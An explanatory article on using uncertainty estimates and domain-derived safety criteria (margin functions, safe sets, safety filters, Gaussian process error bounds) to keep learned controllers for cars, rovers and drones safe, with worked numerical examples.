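# Using uncertainty estimates to keep autonomous control safe

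## Background: learned dynamics, uncertainty and safe sets

An autonomous controller is a program that chooses a machine's actions, such as the steering and braking of a car, without a person directing each one. To choose well, it needs to predict what each action will do. Engineers can derive these predictions from physics, or a program can learn to make them from recordings of the machine at work. Learned predictions tend to be good in situations the recordings cover well but can be badly wrong elsewhere, so many learning methods also estimate how wrong each prediction may be. Using that estimate to keep the machine safe also requires a definition of harm, which data about how the machine moves do not contain.

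### Dynamical systems and Markov decision processes

The state of a system is a minimal set of variables that, together with all future inputs, fixes how the system will evolve. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, add that the choice of variables depends on the job. Position, orientation and velocity may be enough for a car in city traffic, while a racing car may also need its tyres and suspension in the model. In discrete time a dynamical system is then a rule

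x' = f(x, u, d)

where x is the present state, u the action, x' the state one time step later, and d a disturbance, meaning everything else that affects the outcome, such as a gust of wind or a patch of ice. An engineer may assume only that d lies within some set, the disturbance bound, or may go further and give each value of d a probability.

Adding probabilities to the dynamics rule gives a Markov decision process. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, and a transition function P that gives a probability distribution over next states for each available state-action pair. A reward function assigns a number to each such pair. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor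 γ (above 0 and at most 1) sets how much later rewards count. The process is named after the Markov property, which means that, given the current state and action, earlier history adds no information about the next state or reward. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), the transition function serves as a dynamics model, but it can describe a range of next states where a deterministic model gives one.

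Learning either description means estimating f or P from recorded transitions, each a triple of state, action and next state. With a small number of states, counting is enough. If a controller took action a in state s 40 times and reached s' 30 times, the estimate of P(s' | s, a) is 0.75. With continuous states, the usual method is regression, which fits a function to the recorded triples and interpolates between them. Both methods produce a learned dynamics model, but the recorded transitions provide little evidence about states the machine never visited.

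### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the world is random or because data are limited. Badings and colleagues illustrate both with a car. Under the same accelerating force, the car will not reach exactly the same speed each time, because of many small effects that nobody can measure well enough to predict. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge and shrinks as data arrive. For example, engineers may know only that the car's mass is between 950 and 1,050 kg, but the mass has one definite value, which they could find by weighing the car.

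Researchers agree less on how to represent epistemic uncertainty. Badings and colleagues argue that when we know only an interval for the mass, and not which values are more likely, we have no logical basis for treating the mass as random. They consider a probability distribution appropriate when those likelihoods are available, as in Bayesian methods. The choice affects planning, because an interval leads naturally to planning for the worst case and a distribution to planning for the average.

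Both kinds of uncertainty are present in an uncertain Markov decision process, where transitions are random and their probabilities are only partly known. For example, an action might lead to one state with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and to another with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. Because the two probabilities must sum to one and the second is at most 0.4, the first must be at least 0.6. A cautious planner looks for the policy that performs best under the least favourable probabilities the intervals allow. Sampling more transitions narrows the intervals but does not make the transitions themselves less random.

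### Safety criterion, margin function and failure set

Neither kind of uncertainty measures whether an outcome is acceptable. A controller can predict with high confidence that a car is about to hit a wall. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) note in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, a review of 217 papers, that the meaning of "safe" depends on the application and that a designer has to derive it from knowledge of the domain. Their example is autonomous driving, where the criteria might be low path curvature and ample distance from obstacles at the side.

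A safety criterion is a measurable condition on the system's state. A margin function g assigns each state a number that is zero or more when the state meets the criterion and negative when it does not. The failure set contains all states with g(x) < 0. In *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), which covers car racing, these are the states in which the car is off the track or touching another vehicle. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model car that must stay on its track, keep its speed between 0.1 and 1.5 metres per second, and turn no faster than π/3 radians (60 degrees) per second. A designer can combine such conditions into one margin function by computing a margin for each and taking the smallest. The margins can be in different units because only the sign of the result determines whether the state meets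 the criterion.

### Why meeting the criterion now is not enough

Suppose that model car is travelling at 1.4 metres per second, half a metre from a track edge that runs straight across its path. Its margin is positive because it is on the track, within the speed limits and not turning. Its brakes can slow it by at most 1 metre per second each second, so full braking over half a metre only brings it down to about 1 metre per second. In the roughly 0.4 seconds this takes, the steering limits let it turn by only about 15 degrees, so the car leaves the track whatever the controller does. Braking alone would not be enough from further back either, because the criterion forbids the car to drop below 0.1 metres per second, so it would eventually have to turn.

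Roboticists call such a state an inevitable collision state, which *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines as one from which every path the vehicle can physically follow eventually passes through a forbidden state. Oh and colleagues describe the same problem at a hairpin bend, where inexperienced drivers often miss the braking point and the mistake becomes irreversible while the car is still on the tarmac.

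The safe set, as used here, contains the states from which some available sequence of actions keeps the system out of the failure set for all future time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts it with the larger set of states that would count as safe if the controller had no limits, and uses the term "viability kernel" for the largest safe set that a system can achieve. A smaller set also works if, from each of its states, some choice of actions keeps the system inside the set. Engineers call such a set control invariant. Using a smaller set restricts the system's movement more, since the controller must avoid some states from which it could have kept the system safe.

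The safe set depends on the effects of actions, so an error in the dynamics model moves the set's boundary. For example, with 6,000 newtons of braking force and a speed of 20 metres per second, the car of uncertain mass stops within about 32 metres if it weighs 950 kg and within 35 metres if it weighs 1,050 kg. If there is an obstacle 33 metres ahead and no room to steer around it, the state is safe only if the car has the lower mass. To guarantee safety without weighing the car, a designer has to plan for 1,050 kg. More generally, when a disturbance enters the dynamics, the controller must be able to avoid failure for every value within the disturbance bound, so widening the bound either shrinks the safe set or leaves it unchanged.

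### Safety filters

A safety filter uses the safe set to check the main controller's actions while the machine runs, passing those it judges safe and replacing the rest. Wang and colleagues divide the filter into a monitor that tests each proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system in the safe set, and an intervention scheme that overrides any action that fails the test. The system stays safe at every step if it starts in a set where the fallback can keep it, the fallback's own actions pass the test, and the filter rejects every action that fails.

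Some filters intervene only when the system reaches the boundary of the safe set, then switch entirely to the fallback. This leaves the main controller as much freedom as possible, but the switch can be abrupt. Other filters select the permitted action closest to the proposed one. Oh and colleagues compared the two approaches with 83 people in a racing simulator. Drivers who had the gentler corrections reported more comfort and a greater sense of control, and safety was at least as good.

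However, a filter also depends on the quality of its inputs. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists what a filter needs besides correct optimisation: up-to-date state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds, corrective actions that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

### Uncertainty as an alarm and as a record

Tambon and colleagues distinguish two uses of uncertainty estimates. In the more common one, a large estimate suggests that the current prediction may be wrong, so the system ignores the learned component and switches to a safer program. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) takes this approach. A monitor checks for signs that the robot's estimate of its own state has become unreliable. When it triggers, control passes to a fallback that uses only measurements that are still considered reliable. For a drone,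 the fallback might be to land, which means reaching the set of states with zero altitude and zero velocity. The method also restricts what the robot does in normal operation so that the fallback remains feasible at all times.

Tambon and colleagues found the other use in work on Markov decision processes and dynamical systems. In this use, the uncertainty estimate represents what the agent knows about its surroundings, and the agent updates it as it acts. A planner can stay among states where its model has enough data to predict well, gather data near the edge of that region, and extend its range as the uncertainty there falls.

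The distinction affects how researchers check an estimate. They can test an alarm by whether it flags the model when it is wrong and not when it is right, and judge a record by how well it guides exploration. In practice the two roles overlap more than the review suggests, because a controller can use the same variance to avoid a state today and to determine tomorrow, after more data, that it may go there.

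### Schneider's problem: caution while learning

*Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (Schneider, 1996) presented an early controller that used uncertainty in both ways. Schneider asked how a model's uncertainty could be used to prevent catastrophic failure during learning. His example was a factory production line. Staff run it conservatively, so the data cover only a small part of what it could do. Management would like the line to respond faster but cannot risk losing much production while the controller learns.

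Schneider borrowed from dual control, an older theory of controllers that learn as they operate. Dual control divides a decision into three parts. The deterministic part optimizes performance as if the model were correct, the cautionary part accounts for the model's uncertainty, and the probing part takes suboptimal or risky actions to obtain better data. Much of reinforcement learning had focused on encouraging exploration, but Schneider wanted to limit it, and so kept the cautionary part and left out probing.

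His procedure starts with data from an existing controller. It fits a model by Bayesian locally weighted regression, which gives more weight to recorded points near the state in question and returns a probability distribution that widens where there are few of them. (Later work mostly uses Gaussian processes or ensembles for this.) It then computes a policy by dynamic programming, working out the cheapest action from each point on a grid of states, runs that policy, adds the new data, and repeats. Ordinary dynamic programming would take the model's single best guess of the next state:

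V(x) ← min over u of [ L(x, u) + V(f̂(x, u)) ]

Here L is the cost of one step, V(x) is the total future cost from x, and f̂ is the learned model. Where the model's predictions were uncertain, Schneider replaced the last term with its average over the predicted distribution. In his experiment, leaving the grid counted as failure and cost 1,000,000. In a region with little data, the distribution spreads and some of it falls outside the grid. Each percentage point of probability outside the grid adds 10,000 to the expected cost. The controller avoids unfamiliar states because their expected cost is high.

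In a simulated test, the controller had to move a cart with a pole balanced on it to a target 17 units away as fast as possible without ever dropping the pole. A standard linear controller, built from 20 data points, failed from that distance. Dynamic programming that ignored the uncertainty in a model fitted to 50 points also failed. It succeeded from 12 units away but crashed from farther out, because its best path strayed far from the data. The version that accounted for uncertainty reached the target. It kept the pole within 0.13 radians (about 7 degrees) of upright and overshot the target rather than brake hard, for a total penalty of 12,393 on the measure it was minimizing. After two more rounds of data, the penalty was down to 6,270, and the pole had never fallen. Since both dynamic programming controllers used the same 50 points at first, the comparison is good evidence that the uncertainty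 estimate made the difference, though on only one simulated task.

Schneider's controller has no separate safety criterion. He assumed that the cost function would define the catastrophic states, so a crash is a very large cost, and a large enough reduction in cost elsewhere could in principle outweigh a small chance of crashing. More recent work tends to separate safety from task performance. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), a safety filter enforces hard constraints while the policy is still learning its task.

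Schneider himself pointed out the other weakness. His calculation treats the model's error at each time step as an independent random draw, but when the system and model are both smooth, the error at one step is very similar to the error at the next. In effect, the method treats epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric. If a car is heavier than the model assumes, it is heavier at every step, so the errors accumulate instead of partly cancelling. If errors simply add, then over a hundred steps independent errors typically total about ten times the size of a single error, while a constant error totals a hundred times its size at one step.

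## Deriving the safety criterion from domain knowledge

It takes five steps to write a safety criterion that, unlike Schneider's, is separate from the task's costs. The designer names the harm, finds a physical quantity that governs it, sets a threshold for that quantity, writes the result as a margin function, and looks for harms that the function misses.

### Why an uncertainty estimate cannot supply the threshold

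Suppose a learned dynamics model predicts that a car will pass a wall with 0.4 metres to spare, give or take 0.1 metres. Given that uncertainty, the real gap could be 0.3 metres. Whether that is enough depends on other things, such as what the wall is made of. Two test tracks of the same shape, one lined with foam and one with concrete, would produce the same recordings as long as the car never touched the sides, so the model and its uncertainty would be the same on both. But the car should keep further away from the concrete.

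Uncertainty also usually shrinks with new data, while a threshold set from domain knowledge stays the same. If a designer required only a clearance of three standard deviations, a car with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres would stay 0.3 metres from the wall. After enough driving, the standard deviation might fall to 0.01 metres, and the car could then pass 3 centimetres from the wall. Some of the original clearance allowed for prediction error, and it makes sense for that part to shrink. The rest was needed because of the wall itself, so it should stay the same however much data the car collects.

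Unfamiliarity can still be a reasonable proxy for danger. Careful drivers rarely get into dangerous states, so a controller that stays close to recordings of their driving tends to avoid those states too. The proxy fails once the recordings include accidents. Adding crash tests to the training data makes a model more certain about crashes, so a controller that avoided only uncertainty would be less likely to avoid them. It would also avoid an empty car park that nobody had driven through, even though driving there is safe.

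### Curvature

On a bend, the harm is that the car slides off the road or throws its passengers sideways. Lateral acceleration governs both. A car moving at speed v around a circle of radius R changes direction by v/R radians per second, so its velocity changes sideways by v²/R each second. Engineers usually describe the path by its curvature, κ = 1/R, which is zero on a straight road. If a_max is the largest acceptable lateral acceleration, then v²κ must not exceed a_max, which gives

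κ ≤ a_max / v²

If we assume a lateral acceleration limit of 3 m/s², the smallest permitted turning radius is 33 metres at 10 m/s and 133 metres at 20 m/s. Doubling the speed quadruples the radius, so a fixed limit on curvature would be too strict for a slow car or too loose for a fast one.

The margin function is g = a_max − v²|κ|. On a bend with a radius of 100 metres, the margin is 0.75 m/s² for a car at 15 metres per second and −0.24 m/s² at 18 metres per second. A designer could also use a_max/v² − |κ|, which always has the same sign as g, but its value grows without limit as the car slows to a stop. At very low speeds, the steering mechanism limits curvature more tightly than a_max does. For a car with a minimum turning radius of 6 metres, this happens below about 4.2 metres per second.

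The choice of 3 m/s² depends on which harm the designer wants to prevent. Tyres on dry asphalt can typically supply around 8 m/s² before they slide, so on a dry road a limit of 3 m/s² mainly protects comfort. On ice they may supply only about 1 m/s², so a car could slide off the road while well below this limit. To cover both harms, the designer can set a_max to the comfort limit or to a fraction of the available grip, whichever is lower. A learned model can help by estimating the grip and its uncertainty, but it cannot determine how much sliding is acceptable.

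### Clearance

For an obstacle at the side of the path, the harm is a collision, and the quantity that matters is the gap between the car and the obstacle. Controllers usually track a single point on the car, such as its centre, so the designer has to add half the width of each object to the required gap. If the car is 1.8 metres wide, the obstacle is 1.2 metres wide and the required gap is 0.5 metres, the centres must be at least 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.0 metres apart as the car passes. The margin is the distance between the centres, measured across the road, minus 2.0 metres.

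The reference point for a safety criterion is easy to get wrong. In *Safe and Computational Efficient Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Driving*, Acerbo, Van der Auweraer and Son require a simulated car's path, which starts at the car's centre of mass, to stay at least 0.45 metres inside each lane boundary. Unless the boundaries already allow for the car's width, a car 1.8 metres wide could meet this criterion with its side 0.45 metres over the line.

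### Putting the criteria into a learned planner

Zhan, Li, Hu and Tomizuka (2017), in *Safe and feasible motion generation for autonomous driving via constrained policy net*, used criteria for curvature and lateral clearance to train a neural network to plan a car's path. Such networks usually learn by imitating an expert, with a penalty on the squared distance between their path and the expert's. But this penalty is the same for a path 10 centimetres too close to a wall as for one 10 centimetres too far away, so Zhan and colleagues added terms to the training loss that penalize breaking the criteria.

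Acerbo and colleagues built on this work with a network that learned lane keeping from an optimizing controller, which planned comfortable paths within hard lane limits. The network output the coefficients of a B-spline, a smooth curve that always stays within the smallest convex shape containing its coefficients. If the coefficients were inside the lane limits, the whole path was too, including the stretches between the points a planner would normally check. The extra loss was zero inside the limits and rose by 1,000 for each metre that a coefficient went beyond them.

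The network then drove the simulated car, the expert showed what it would have done in each state the car reached, and the researchers retrained the network on the enlarged data set. On the first drive, the network without the extra loss crashed, while the network with it stayed on the road. But the network with the extra loss got worse after the second drive and eventually crashed too. Acerbo and colleagues suggest that the theoretical guarantees for this training procedure may not hold once the loss includes more than imitation. They also tried several other penalty functions, some of which did worse than no penalty. Adding a sensible criterion to the loss is apparently not enough by itself, because the network can still violate the criterion to imitate the expert more closely.

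Part of the difficulty is choosing the penalty weight. If it is too low, the network still violates the constraint, and if it is too high, the penalty can outweigh the task objective. Lagrangian methods avoid fixing the weight in advance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that they turn the constrained problem into an unconstrained one with an adjustable multiplier on the violation. Training raises the multiplier while the policy violates the constraint too often and can lower it afterwards. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) uses this approach for a drone avoiding obstacles, replacing hand-weighted penalties with an explicit constraint. It measures violations with a cost based on clearance. The cost has an upper bound, which limits how far it can dominate training.

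In 2025, Huang, Zhang and colleagues applied learnable multipliers to driving. Their planner outputs control actions, and a simple model of the car's motion turns these into a path. The training loss penalizes violations of constraints, including a lane limit based on the car's signed lateral distance from a reference line. Because the designers specify what counts as a violation, the method needs no expert paths and can learn from data full of violations, but it depends entirely on that specification being correct.

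### When swerving and braking both fail

A car can meet its curvature and clearance criteria separately and still be unable to meet both a moment later. Suppose a stationary obstacle lies 30 metres ahead, directly in the car's path, and the car has to move 2 metres sideways to pass it. The simplest swerve consists of two equal arcs, one turning away from the obstacle and the other straightening the car up again. A gentle arc of curvature κ moves the car sideways by about κs²/2 over a forward distance s. Each arc covers half the total forward distance L and half the sideways shift y, so

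y/2 = κ(L/2)²/2, and therefore κ = 4y/L²

With y = 2 m and L = 30 m, the curvature κ is 0.0089 per metre, which corresponds to a radius of about 113 m. Lateral acceleration reaches 3 m/s² at 18.4 m/s, and taking this swerve any faster violates the curvature criterion.

Stopping from speed v at a steady deceleration b takes v²/(2b) metres. At 6 m/s², the car can stop within 30 metres from any speed up to 19.0 metres per second. Between 18.4 and 19.0 it can brake in time but not swerve in time, and above 19.0 it can do neither. A car driving straight at 20 metres per second with 30 metres of clear road ahead has not yet broken any criterion, but it is already outside the safe set if swerving and braking are its only options.

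The car can also brake during the swerve. At 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration, the 2-metre shift takes 1.63 seconds. If the car also slows at 6 m/s² throughout, it can complete the shift within 30 metres from a starting speed of up to 23.3 m/s. The tyres must then supply a combined acceleration of 6.7 m/s², which is feasible on dry asphalt but not on every wet road.

These figures are also optimistic. The controller needs time to detect the obstacle and react, and a delay of 0.2 seconds lowers the limit for swerving to 16.4 metres per second and for braking alone to 17.8. The two arcs also require the steering to jump from one side to the other. *G2 smooth, curvature constrained, local motion planning for automated vehicles* (Oh, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) avoids such jumps by building paths from three clothoids, curves whose curvature changes steadily along their length. If the curvature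 in the 30-metre swerve rises steadily over the first quarter, reverses over the middle half and returns to zero over the last quarter, its peak is twice as high as with two arcs. The speed limit for swerving without any delay then falls from 18.4 to 13.0 metres per second. A car that can steer faster than this would have a limit between these two speeds.

The designer also has to decide whether both criteria deserve equal weight. At 20 metres per second the two-arc swerve needs 3.6 m/s², which is uncomfortable but well within the grip of dry tyres. If 3 m/s² is a comfort limit, the car should exceed it rather than hit something. A combined margin function that takes the smallest of the separate margins correctly detects that the state breaks a criterion, but it cannot account for this preference, because shortfalls of 0.6 m/s² and 0.3 metres have no common scale. The designer can rank the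 criteria, or leave comfort to the task objective and base the safety criterion on grip. With a limit of 7 m/s², the same swerve would be possible up to 28 metres per second.

### Where thresholds come from

Safety criteria often come from machine specifications. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) bases its criterion for a simulated Mars rover on the Mars Science Laboratory, which can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. It fails on steeper slopes and may be damaged. The figure comes from a 2007 guide to choosing the landing site, so it predates the rover's driving on Mars.

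Turchetta and colleagues set their limit at 25 degrees, which they describe as conservative. Their map consists of one-metre squares, and the rover moves between neighbouring squares. A slope of 25 degrees corresponds to a climb of 0.47 metres per square, so in the terms used here the margin is

g = H(s) − H(s') + 0.47

where H(s) is the height of the present square and H(s') that of the next. A climb of 0.40 metres leaves a margin of 0.07 metres, and one of 0.50 metres breaks the criterion even though the machine could manage it.

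The 5-degree buffer amounts to about 0.11 metres per step, which is about one standard deviation of the noise in the difference between two height measurements. The researchers assume a standard deviation of 0.075 metres for each measurement, which gives about 0.106 metres for the difference between two independent ones. Their algorithm also estimates the uncertainty in the terrain and allows for it separately. A designer who combines a buffered threshold with an uncertainty estimate should say which errors each one covers. Otherwise both may cover the same error and make the machine more cautious than necessary, or people may assume that one of them covers wheel slip when neither does.

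Engineers can test a specification, but the result applies only to the conditions of the test. A wheel that climbs a 30-degree slope of firm rock may slip on loose sand. Limits derived from physics, such as the curvature limit, carry over to new conditions more easily because their assumptions are explicit, so an engineer can replace the grip of dry asphalt with that of ice.

Regulations and operating rules set other thresholds, such as speed limits and minimum distances between aircraft or between people and industrial robots. For these thresholds, a public body or standards committee has already decided how much risk is acceptable, a decision a manufacturer might otherwise make in its own favour. The rules also depend on assumptions. A distance adequate for a robot arm with a known stopping time may be too short for a faster one, and a rule written for human operators may depend on human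 reaction times.

Safety standards do not always provide a numerical criterion. Tambon and colleagues write that ISO 26262, for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, and DO-178C, for airborne software, set requirements according to the level of risk. Someone still has to translate a requirement into a quantity that the controller can measure. In 2021, Tambon and colleagues found no released standard specifically for certifying machine learning, although several were in development.

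A threshold can also be too strict. *Brain-SAD* (2026), a framework for safe driving control, points out that an overly restrictive boundary reduces the reward a policy can achieve. It can also rule out emergency manoeuvres that would avoid a collision, if the controller treats the limit as absolute. For example, lowering the lateral acceleration limit from 3 to 2.5 m/s² makes ordinary driving gentler, but it reduces the maximum speed for the two-arc swerve around the obstacle from 18.4 to 16.8 m/s.

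### Learning a criterion from labelled states

When a hazard is hard to describe in equations, engineers can train a program to recognize it from examples. Srinivasan, Dabholkar and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions Using a Supervised Machine Learning Approach*, did this for a robot moving through unknown surroundings in simulation. They took samples of safe and unsafe states from a laser scanner and separated them with a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. The resulting function was the robot's barrier function, a margin function that a controller can use to limit how fast the robot approaches the boundary. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) trains a neural network for a similar purpose, using states labeled safe or unsafe. An output of zero or more means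 that a state is safe.

A safety function learned from labelled samples has the right sign where the classifier is correct, but its size may have no physical meaning. An output of 0.3 does not mean that the robot has 0.3 metres to spare. Between the samples, the position of the boundary depends on the classifier's assumptions. Errors in the labels also become errors in the function. If the laser scanner misses a glass door, for example, the training data may mark the doorway as safe. Labelling still requires a decision about what counts as harm, whether a person or an automated system assigns the labels.

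The definition of a label matters as much as its accuracy. If "unsafe" means that the car is touching something, the classifier learns the failure set. It will then label the car safe at 20 metres per second and 30 metres from the obstacle, even though the car can neither swerve nor stop in time. If "unsafe" means that the car later crashed, the label also depends on who was driving, because a poor driver crashes from states that a good controller could have handled. One method in the review by Tambon and colleagues uses data from weaker agents, which fail often, to predict failures in stronger ones. This provides many more examples of failure, but the predictions are useful only if the stronger agents tend to fail in similar situations.

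Some systems combine learned and written criteria. Tambon and colleagues also describe a driving agent with a recurrent neural network, a type that processes sequences, trained to predict whether future states would lead to an accident. Combining the network with hand-written rules significantly reduced collisions on a simulated highway. This combination seems sensible because a written rule can cover a rare but well-understood danger with almost no examples, while the network can learn patterns that nobody thought to write down.

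### Learning a criterion from demonstrations

Inverse constraint learning infers constraints from recordings of competent behaviour, without examples of failure. It assumes that the demonstrator was pursuing a known goal and looks for restrictions that would explain the route taken. If the shortest path crosses a strip of ground and every demonstrator drives around it, the strip is probably off limits. A typical procedure plans the best path without the unknown constraint, compares it with the demonstrations, and marks the states that only the planner visits as less acceptable. It then replans with the updated constraint and repeats the comparison until the planned and demonstrated paths look alike.

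Rezaee and Yadmellat (2021), in *How To Not Drive*, applied the idea to NGSIM, a public set of vehicle trajectories recorded on American roads. They described driving as a Markov decision process with constraints and assumed that everything except the constraints was known. An optimizing planner that used the learned constraints collided in less than 1% of cases and rarely left the road. This is good evidence that recordings of ordinary driving contain information about where not to drive. It is weaker evidence that the learned criterion is safe enough to use alone, since human drivers collide far less often than once in a hundred manoeuvres. Rezaee and Yadmellat propose adding the constraints to existing driving systems.

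Later work has extended the approach to safety filters. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses expert demonstrations to train a neural network as a barrier function, so engineers do not have to write the failure set by hand.

However, people avoid states for many reasons. Drivers may keep a metre away from a kerb because the lane is wide, although half a metre would be safe. If the assumed goal leaves out their preference for the middle of the lane, the method can mistake the habit for a constraint. It can also miss real dangers, such as a cliff that lies in the opposite direction from every destination. Comparing the demonstrators with the unconstrained planner does not reveal the cliff, because neither would go near it. The omission becomes clear only when the machine gets a new task. If most of the recorded drivers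 follow the car ahead too closely, the learned criterion will probably allow that too.

### Deriving a criterion from language

Many safety requirements are already written down in traffic codes, operating manuals and instructions such as "keep well back from cyclists". A designer can ask a language model to turn them into measurable quantities and candidate thresholds. This could save a lot of work, and the model may list hazards that the designer had forgotten.

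However, "well back" does not specify a distance, so the model has to choose one. Its answer might look as precise as a measured value even if it came from text about a different vehicle. For example, it might suggest a lateral acceleration limit of 3 m/s², which is plausible for passenger comfort but dangerous on ice. A mistake in units or in the sign of a margin could also be hard to spot in otherwise convincing code. The designer can catch many of these errors by deriving the threshold independently and running the margin function on examples with an obvious answer, such as a stationary car on an empty road and a car touching a wall.

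### Looking for missing hazards

A machine can cause harm even when every component works as specified. Tambon and colleagues discuss a standard for this situation, ISO/PAS 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers unexpected behaviour in the absence of a fault, including in scenarios the designers did not anticipate, whereas ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. The researchers point out that a learned system's algorithm may do what it learned to do but not what its designers intended, and that the standard gives no strict criteria for typical machine learning problems such as unfamiliar inputs.

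The US Federal Aviation Administration has proposed a broader set of tests, the Overarching Properties. Intent requires the defined behaviour to be correct and complete compared with the desired behaviour. A safety criterion that omits a hazard fails on intent, and testing against that criterion will not reveal the omission. Correctness requires the implementation to do what the definition specifies under foreseeable conditions, and acceptability requires that nothing beyond the definition has an unacceptable effect on safety. Tambon and colleagues consider the properties a better fit for machine learning than DO-178C but harder to enforce, because they lack a clear checklist.

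One way to find hazards that a criterion misses is to take a state in which every margin is positive and ask how someone or something could still get hurt. The rover's slope criterion restricts only climbing. Driving downhill makes H(s) − H(s') positive, so the margin is positive however steep the descent, and the rover could enter a crater that it cannot climb out of. Turchetta and colleagues therefore separately require that the rover always have a safe way back. Their margin still does not account for the risk of tipping over on the way down. The one-metre squares can also hide much smaller rocks or gaps.

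The same exercise exposes a gap in the criteria for the car. Suppose it is travelling at 19 metres per second and brakes at 6 m/s² for the obstacle 30 metres ahead. It stops just in time, without turning, so it meets the curvature and clearance criteria throughout. Another car is following 15 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver starts braking equally hard one second later. In that time the following car travels 19 metres, 4 metres more than the original gap, so it hits the first car from behind. The designer can add a margin for the distance to the car behind, but braking gently enough for the following driver would take the first car more than 30 metres, so it could not stop before the obstacle.

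## Estimating a learned model's uncertainty and checking the estimate

A margin function turns a predicted state into a number, but the prediction may be wrong. A predicted clearance of half a metre is comfortable if predictions are usually within 5 centimetres of the truth, but it gives almost no assurance if they are often off by half a metre. Every way of estimating that error depends on assumptions about the function being learned, so the estimate needs checking against real errors.

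### Gaussian processes

Suppose a car is learning how much grip a road offers. Engineers expect about 7 m/s², and the car learns the deviation from that figure as it drives. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) applies the same idea to dynamics. Engineers write a nominal model, and a Gaussian process learns the difference between that model's predictions and the recorded next states.

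A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The designer chooses a kernel k(x, x'), which is the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, which for a prior variance of 1 is

k(x, x') = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²))

where d is the distance between the inputs. The length scale ℓ determines how far away a measurement is still informative. Given n noisy measurements y, the mean and variance at a new input x are

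μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x)

Here K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between the measured inputs, k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and each measured input, σ² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. With one measurement, the matrices become numbers, and the formulas reduce to μ = ky/(1 + σ²) and s² = 1 − k²/(1 + σ²).

Suppose the length scale is 10 metres, the noise variance is 0.01, and the car measures a deviation of −0.8 m/s² at one spot.

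| Distance from the measurement | Kernel value | Predicted deviation (m/s²) | Standard deviation (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1.00 | −0.79 | 0.10 |
| 5 m | 0.88 | −0.70 | 0.48 |
| 10 m | 0.61 | −0.48 | 0.80 |
| 20 m | 0.14 | −0.11 | 0.99 |

At 20 metres the measurement has almost no effect, and the prediction is close to what the engineers assumed at the start. The standard deviation here covers only epistemic uncertainty. To get the variance of a predicted sensor reading, the designer has to square the standard deviation and add the noise variance of 0.01.

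The variance s² depends on where the car has taken measurements but not on the measured value y, which does not appear in the formula. If the car had measured a surprising −4 m/s², which would suggest ice, the standard deviation 5 metres away would still be 0.48.

### When the kernel is wrong

The squared-exponential kernel suits functions that are smooth and vary at about the same rate everywhere, so it is a poor fit for grip on a road with patches of ice. Even for a smooth function, the length scale can be wrong. If grip really varies with a length scale of 5 metres and the designer uses 10, the calculated standard deviation 5 metres from the measurement is still 0.48, but the typical error is 0.84. An interval of two standard deviations either side of the prediction then contains the true grip only about 74% of the time, instead of the intended 95% or so.

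Designers usually fit the length scale by choosing the value that makes the recorded measurements most probable. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) describes this procedure and then holds the fitted values fixed when computing error bounds, so the bounds don't account for uncertainty in the length scale. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) accounts for that uncertainty by computing a region of plausible values and a bound that allows for all of them. The bound did better than a standard Gaussian process in regression tests. But it applies to kernels that treat every part of the road alike, so it would not help much with the ice.

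### Error bounds with unknown constants

A safety proof usually needs an interval that contains the true function f at every input at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Researchers construct one by multiplying the standard deviation by a factor β, so that |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βs(x) for all x. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, review several valid choices of β. For a noise variance below 1, one of them is

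β = B + (R/σ)√(ln det(I + K/σ²) − 2 ln δ)

where R limits the size of the noise and B is an upper limit on the function's norm. The norm measures how large the function is and how quickly it varies, relative to the kernel. In the grip example, a function that equals 1 at two points 5 metres apart has a norm of at least 1.03. One that drops from 1 to −1 over the same distance has a norm of at least 4.1.

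With R = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and the single grip measurement, the second term of β is 3.7. The interval 5 metres away is ±2.3 m/s² if B is 1 and ±6.6 m/s² if B is 10. With the larger interval, the lower limit on grip is below zero, so the car could not safely do anything.

But engineers do not know B. Any norm calculated from measurements is only a lower limit, because the function may vary more between the measured points. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would let an engineer derive a value for B from realistic knowledge of a machine.

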